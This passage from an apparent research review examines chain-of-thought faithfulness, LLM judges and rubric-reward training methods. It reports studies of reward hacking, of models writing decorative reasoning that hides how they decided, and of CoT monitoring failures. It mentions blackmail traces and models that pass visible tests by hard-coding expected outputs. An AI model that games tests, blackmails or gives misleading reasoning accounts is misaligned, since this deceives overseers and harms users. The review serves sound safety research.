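| Step-by-step arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% |

For DeepSeek and Claude, conflicting cues had the largest effect by far. That is encouraging, because hard decisions usually involve conflict. But a close verdict changes more easily by chance, and each task had only 100 examples.

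Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning makes steps affect the answer, mainly because OpenAI's o4-mini changed its verdict on ordinary reviews after 88% of deletions. This figure is doubtful because o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time when it saw just one of its sentences. Guessing between positive and negative would match the original verdict about half the time, so many of its replies probably contained no usable verdict.

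In *MoReBench*, replacing a model's trace with an opposing argument reversed most choices, but that doesn't show which part of the argument mattered. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a better-controlled comparison, in which two models either thought about what was morally at stake before acting or spent the same length of text on an unrelated task. Moral deliberation brought their actions closer to their own moral judgments than the unrelated task did. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%. So mentioning a norm can have some influence by itself, and deliberation can add to it. However, OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the length limit in only 8% of runs, compared with 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the models to think about morality may also have signalled which action the researchers wanted.

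*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed models on 100 medical exam questions, blanking out one reasoning step at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removal helped about as often as it hurt, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

A larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), edited both questions and traces for 14 models. In 72.9% of cases where the researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, the new trace did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. However, two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, and a good doctor might also ignore a change that doesn't affect the answer. The 72.9% figure also excludes traces that mention the new detail without using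 it. The more relevant results are that accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the traces and when they didn't ask for reasoning at all. Most of the models were small, and the researchers could not see the traces of the closed ones.

### Why arithmetic gives different results

In arithmetic, a later step often needs the number from an earlier one, so a corrupted number can carry through to a recognisably wrong answer. Several reasons may support the same conclusion in a judgment, and removing any one of them may leave enough support. Finding that few steps are necessary is therefore weaker evidence of empty reasoning in a judgment than in a long calculation.

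Whether the written steps affect the answer also depends on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. They used probes and early answering to find out when each model had settled on its answer, and a separate model to judge when the text revealed one. On MMLU-Redux, the answer was often predictable almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, the text tracked the model's internal confidence much more closely, especially for DeepSeek-R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise finds that written reasoning begins to drive the answer as a task approaches the limit of a model's ability.

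Even on hard problems, part of the trace may come too late. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models' answers to mathematics, logic and science questions usually settled within a single sentence. One model, gemma-4-26B, often reached that point after only 13 to 23% of its trace. For gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43 to 68%. The researchers then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics:

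| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer kept, corruption before the answer settled | Answer kept, corruption afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model could still read the correct earlier reasoning when the researchers corrupted the later text, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they removed everything after it. Heavy corruption of the later text also changed 28% of answers, so the model was still reading it.

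Many judgments need less calculation than a competition problem, so a model may make them before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a software tool before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activations linked to that decision reversed 7 to 79% of choices, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace instead of resisting it. An early decision can still be a good one, because the model may have weighed everything while reading the question, but its written deliberation then provides little evidence that it did.

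### Judges and human readers

These tests run a model many times, whereas a judge in rubric training typically reads each answer once. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) examined how well judges assess reasoning from the text alone. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

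When asked about the altered step directly, the judges rejected it 83 to 95% of the time. When given the full solution, they identified the altered step only 56 to 68% of the time. They also reported errors in 40 to 55% of the unaltered solutions. In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, and the judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4. This suggests that rubrics that give points for explaining how a conclusion follows may be unreliable, although judges may behave differently outside mathematics.

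Even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a judge can spot a consideration that is mentioned but not weighed, because a step can follow logically from the one before it and have no effect on the answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a judge that labels each attribute of a patient as not mentioned, mentioned or influential, because models often restate all the attributes at the start and then ignore some of them. The judge's labels matched all of the researchers' own, including 498 labels on 30 traces. But the judge and the researchers read the same text, so their agreement shows only that a judge can tell whether a trace presents an attribute as an influence, not whether the attribute actually influenced the answer.

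*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared eleven methods for detecting unfaithful traces, including model judges, on more than 1,000 expert-annotated traces. Detection was harder in knowledge-intensive fields and for more advanced models, where people would most want to rely on it.

People do not seem to be much better at this. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences in a trace would change a later sentence if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the study measured effects on later sentences, and those effects may not change the answer.

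In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), researchers trained a model to forget the content of a reasoning step and measured how much its answer changed. The correlation between this change and how relevant readers found the steps was only 0.27, even after the researchers excluded steps whose removal made the original answer more likely.

### Objections to the tests

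An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A test that uses handwritten edits can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the answer.

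Editing can also exaggerate a step's influence, perhaps because a false sentence gives the model a new claim to follow. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at each step with activations from a run on a changed question. By this test, 77% of the steps written by Qwen3-4B affected its answer. They found that text-editing tests tended to give higher figures, particularly on easy problems.

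Deletion also misses reasons that appear twice. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, address this by corrupting a step once with the earlier text intact and once with the earlier text corrupted too:

score = ½ ( |effect with earlier text intact| + |effect with earlier text corrupted| )

Suppose a trace says twice that drug B is safer. If the first statement is intact, corrupting the second might lower the probability of recommending B only from 90% to 89%, an effect of 0.01. If the first is already corrupted, corrupting the second might lower the probability from 70% to 20%, an effect of 0.50. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.255, so the second statement no longer looks decorative.

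Many steps fail even this more forgiving test. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with more than a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less. The method corrupts numbers, so testing moral or medical arguments would require another way to change a reason without making the text incoherent.

Macar and colleagues dealt with repetition by rewriting the trace until a removed idea stopped reappearing. When they replaced a sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. The difference between plans and statements about survival became clear only when the idea was completely gone.

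Probes have a different weakness: they may detect the option the model is about to name rather than the answer it has decided on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in traces that ended in the correct answer. Their probe identified the option about to be named 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The problem doesn't affect every probe, since in a different setup, with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. Early answering provides a separate check.

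The choice of cases can also affect the result. Pan and Pan (2026) found that counting only correctly answered arithmetic problems raised the measured influence of the reasoning by 7.4 percentage points (*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*).

Finally, a step that doesn't change the answer may still be a real check. A doctor who looks up a patient's allergies and finds none will prescribe the same drug as before, but looking was still worthwhile. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) makes a similar distinction between reasoning that a model doesn't really follow and a detour that it follows without needing it for the answer.

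Signs of hesitation are only a rough guide to whether a model is really checking its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost entirely in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot. But in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), QwQ-32B repeatedly wrote "but wait" and reconsidered without reaching consistent verdicts. Harder dilemmas could explain both the hesitation and the inconsistency.

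A better test is to add an error to the trace before a step that checks for it. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the numbers earlier in a trace, a correct verification step sometimes led the model back to the right answer, and sometimes the model ignored it. For the hospital's question, a tester could insert a false statement that drug A is safer, leave in a later sentence that correctly rechecks the safety data, and see whether the model returns to its original recommendation.

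## Training methods meant to make considerations count

Tests of reasoning traces can show that a stated reason had no effect on an answer, but they don't change the model. Researchers have also proposed new training methods. Some change the rubric or how its criteria are combined into a score, and their experiments measured only the quality of the answers. Others are meant to tie a model's conclusion to its reasoning, and two of those experiments also measured whether the reasoning influenced the conclusion.

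### Subtracting points for length

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* reproduces the formula behind HealthBench Professional's length adjustment:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1, the length is in characters and excludes the reasoning trace, and c is 0.0000294. Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lower the score by about 3 points out of 100, and an answer under 2,000 characters gains points. According to *InclusionMed*, a very long answer can score below zero because the benchmark limits only the final average to its normal range.

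The KMed team also applied the formula to HealthBench Hard, with a larger c that lowers the score by about 8 points for each additional 1,000 characters. This reversed the ranking of two models. The reported figures imply that KMed-31B scored about 42 before the adjustment and GPT-5.6-sol about 39, with GPT-5.6-sol's answers less than half as long. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.

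A length penalty works better against padding than against empty mentions, because naming a consideration takes few characters. The penalty for a 150-character sentence is about 0.4 points on HealthBench Professional and 1.2 on HealthBench Hard. In the editing experiment by Liu and colleagues, naming one more checklist item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. The rubrics differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model trained with either penalty would probably still gain reward by adding the sentence.

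### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric gives a model the same target at every step of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a new random share of each question's criteria at each step and score all 16 answers to the question on the rest.

Suppose one answer beats another by 4 points on the full rubric. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, hiding half the criteria removes it half the time. If the lead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, hiding half removes all of it only about one time in 16. Training therefore rewards a trick that satisfies a single criterion less reliably than an answer that is better in many ways.

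The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows its average scores between steps 400 and 600, by which time the models trained on full rubrics had passed their peak:

| Model size and field | Full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
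|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it only slowed the decline. The largest science model's score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a further medical run, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

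Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover safety, hiding each one independently half the time hides all three in only one step out of eight, on average. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

Neither version of Rubric Dropout changes the criteria themselves. By the paper's calculation, hiding criteria changes only the scale of an answer's average advantage, and adds the most noise when that advantage depends on one criterion. An answer that names every consideration in the rubric meets many criteria, so it would keep its lead almost regardless of which ones were hidden. Rubric Dropout may therefore work better against a stock phrase or template than against a long list of accurate but unused points.

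### Repairing criteria that answers exploit

Hiding a criterion also doesn't make the judge apply it more strictly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

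To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. If GPT-5.5 did remove all the required content, the result suggests that both judges often gave points for general remarks on the right subject.

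MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and rewrites unclear ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite replaces the original only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a reviewer finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

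Fan and Yoon tested the method on PubMedQA, where a model reads a research abstract and answers a medical question with yes, no or maybe. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO, rising from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 51.6% to 72.0% for Gemma-e2b. For each model, the best of three other training algorithms came within 2 percentage points of MetaRubric, so the repaired rubrics may account for only a small part of these gains. Like GPQA, PubMedQA gives no credit for merely mentioning a finding, but a correct answer doesn't show which findings led to it.

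RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repairs a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

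Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the next best method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics from a language model. A version of the method that wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached 72.8%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. All these results measure answer quality.

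RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the answer gets full marks. In the bicarbonate example, summing the points let the dangerous answer outscore the safe one without getting full marks. That answer would not count as a successful attack, so it would not trigger a repair of the rubric.

### Making one criterion depend on another

Grouping criteria, as ProRubric does, is one way to stop minor points from making up for a missed decision. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* instead specifies which criteria depend on which. Before training, a graph links each criterion to its prerequisites, and the reward then discounts credit for a criterion whose prerequisite is unmet. For a criterion with one prerequisite:

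adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one.

In the invented case of the man on a blood thinner who hit his head, telling him to go to hospital could be a strong prerequisite for explaining the bleeding risk and listing warning signs, and a weak one for the three minor mentions. The answer that tells him to rest at home would then keep a fifth of its 5 points for the explanation and warning signs, and three fifths of its 6 points for the minor mentions. Its score would fall from 0.69 to 0.29, while the answer that sends him to hospital would stay at 0.63.

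The discount worked better than withholding the credit completely. On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 when trained with the discount, 56.7 with the plain sum and 54.6 with complete withholding. The order was the same on tests of writing and legal work, and with a Llama model. All scores are averages of three runs. Complete withholding may do worse because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it.

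A model that makes the right recommendation gets full credit for every reason it lists. A model that tells everyone with a head injury to go to hospital would get all the points for explaining the risk from the blood thinner, even if the blood thinner made no difference to its advice. The study wouldn't reveal this because it measured answer quality.

### Testing a remedy against a planted flaw

Most of these experiments use a stronger judge as a stand-in for true quality, and that judge may share some of the training judge's weaknesses. A more controlled test could follow Wang and colleagues, who planted flaws in the judge. Their environment, CHERRL, records two scores for each answer. The model learns from the score that includes a bonus for the planted feature, and the clean score leaves that bonus out.

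The researchers date the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the gap between the scores passes a set threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passes its own. In the six runs where hacking occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478.

Researchers could test a remedy by running the same training with and without it and checking whether the remedy delays hacking and keeps the clean score rising. For empty mentions, the planted feature could be a consideration that the answer names but never uses. The flaw would have to be in the part of the reward that the remedy changes. CHERRL adds its bonus to the total, so Rubric Dropout would not change the bonus, however many criteria it hid. A fair test of Rubric Dropout would make the judge too generous on particular criteria. The clean score would still be imperfect, because it comes from a language model with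 its own flaws.

### A rubric that checks derivations

Rubrics can also require a conclusion to follow from the reasoning. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained with a reward only for correct final answers. It often reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They use the term Miracle Step for a point where the correct result suddenly appears without a valid derivation. On one problem about a pair of functions, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explaining where it came from.

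The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some of these answers from its earlier training data, but their evidence is correlational. When they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of flawed solution.

For the new reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem. The rubrics require a solution to link its steps explicitly and check that each operation is allowed, but they allow any valid method. A small model trained to judge solutions reads each one in full and gives it a single score from 0 to 10.

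Yuan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with this reward. It produced 50 Miracle Steps, compared with 175 for the model trained on final answers. Each model also had 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The rubric-trained model found at least one correct and soundly argued solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other model. It also got more final answers right on all four test sets. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged which solutions were sound, but a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

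This is good evidence against the general claim that rubrics teach models to list things. Rewarding only the conclusion had encouraged unsupported answers, and the rubric discouraged them. But the method needs a judge that can check the derivation, and even in mathematics 17.6% of the solutions with the top score were flawed. A choice between a safer drug and a more effective one is harder to check, because both facts can be correct and every sentence can follow from the one before without the text establishing how much each fact should count.

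The judges also assessed soundness from the text alone. The experiment with immediate answers tested the model trained on final answers, so it doesn't show whether the rubric-trained model relied on its derivations or just wrote better ones for answers it had already reached.

### Comparing conclusions across cases

When a judge can't check the derivation, the reward could be based on a comparison of the model's conclusions in related cases. Pres, Li and colleagues propose a version of this for reasoning traces in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). The trainer changes the factors described as decisive in a trace and checks whether the model's new answer matches what the original reasoning implied. A consistent pair of answers scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1, and training combines this score with its usual objective. The paper argues for the approach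 but reports no experiment on this version.

Pres and colleagues warn that a model might pass such a test by becoming too cautious to ever contradict itself, so they would keep the ordinary rewards for helpfulness. Another weakness is that the model chooses which considerations to call decisive. A model choosing an antibiotic could cite only the bacterial infection as decisive, pass the test by recommending no antibiotic when the infection is viral instead, and never be asked about allergies.

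A model could also pass by changing its description instead of its behaviour. Jia and colleagues mention a related method, counterfactual simulation training, which rewards traces that help a second model predict the first model's answers to changed prompts. Like Plunkett and colleagues' training on accurate self-reports, this could make a model report more accurately that it ignores safety without giving safety more weight in its decisions.

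A paired-case reward avoids both problems by letting the tester choose the fact and scoring only the conclusions. Suppose a woman has a bacterial throat infection and the model has to choose between amoxicillin, which is a form of penicillin, and an unrelated antibiotic. She has no known allergies, so amoxicillin is the usual choice. The tester asks again with one fact added. The model earns 1 point if both of its answers are right and 0 otherwise, so its conclusion has to change when the new fact matters and stay the same when it doesn't. The table shows what three models would earn:

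| Added fact | Right response | Model that ignores the fact | Model that switches at any alarming fact | Model that uses the fact properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reaction to penicillin | Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe reaction to peanuts | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drives a blue car | Keep | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every irrelevant fact in training were as bland as the blue car, a model could get full marks by changing its answer whenever an added fact sounded alarming. It would then wrongly advise against amoxicillin for people with peanut allergies. An unbalanced set of pairs has a similar effect, because if the conclusion should change in 80% of them, a model that overreacts gets at least 80% of the points.

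The irrelevant facts used in training need to be as common and as alarming as the relevant ones, and worded similarly. Good examples are a brother's reaction to penicillin and an old note of a penicillin allergy that later tests ruled out. A model might still memorise these exceptions, so the final test should use kinds of fact that never appeared in training.

MetaRubric trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as a patient's age. But it scores each answer separately, against a rubric for that version of the prompt, so its reward never directly compares the two conclusions.

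The larger difficulty is that many decisions have no agreed turning point. In the hospital example, the model that weighed safety still recommended drug A after the bad news whenever A was much more effective. Rewarding the model only for switching would push the decision weight of safety too high. Rewarding any fall in the probability of choosing A would not require a switch, but it would set no upper limit on the shift, so it would also favour overreaction. The tester has to decide how large a shift is reasonable, which means taking a position on how much safety should count.

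### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the text of the reasoning trace contributes directly to updates to the model's parameters. Two others block the answer's direct connections to the prompt during learning, one of them only for the learning signal. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

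They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint and rarely mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often. The researchers measured influence by changing the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and comparing the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, changing the trace had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more.

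The methods mostly made shortcuts easier to see without making them less common. In a programming task, models trained with every method learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs instead of fixing the code, and about a third of their solutions passed the hidden tests. With three of the methods, including CoT Gradient, the trace usually revealed this shortcut. A model trained on ordinary mathematics with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as a model with standard training, but it continued to mention the hints in its traces.

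*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give the answer that a reasoning trace supports. The training data include traces that argue for a different answer to the same question, correct traces paired with misleading questions, and traces with no question at all. When the model answers a new question, the method also blocks the answer's attention to the question, so that information from the question can reach the answer only through the trace.

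The researchers measured influence in four ways. They replaced the trace with dots, cut it short, substituted a trace for a different answer, and changed the question while keeping the trace. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the answer depends more on the trace. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice science questions:

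| Method | ARC-Easy, influence | ARC-Easy, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, influence | ARC-Challenge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 92.2% | 0.297 | 86.2% |
| Training only | 0.217 | 94.6% | 0.320 | 88.8% |
| Blocking only | 0.627 | 93.4% | 0.630 | 84.4% |
| Both | 0.646 | 94.4% | 0.650 | 86.8% |

Nearly all the gain in the trace's influence on the answer came from blocking, and much of that gain was predictable. If the answer can't draw on the question directly, changing the question while keeping the trace should hardly affect the answer, and replacing the trace with dots removes most of the information the answer can depend on. Any change in the model's habits would have to come from training, which had a small effect on its own.

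Blocking also doesn't guarantee that the written words carry the information. The model forms its internal representation of the trace while reading the question, so facts from the question can reach the answer through that representation even if the trace never states them. All four measures treat the trace as a whole, so a model that copied its answer from the last line would score well even if none of the considerations listed above that line had affected the answer.
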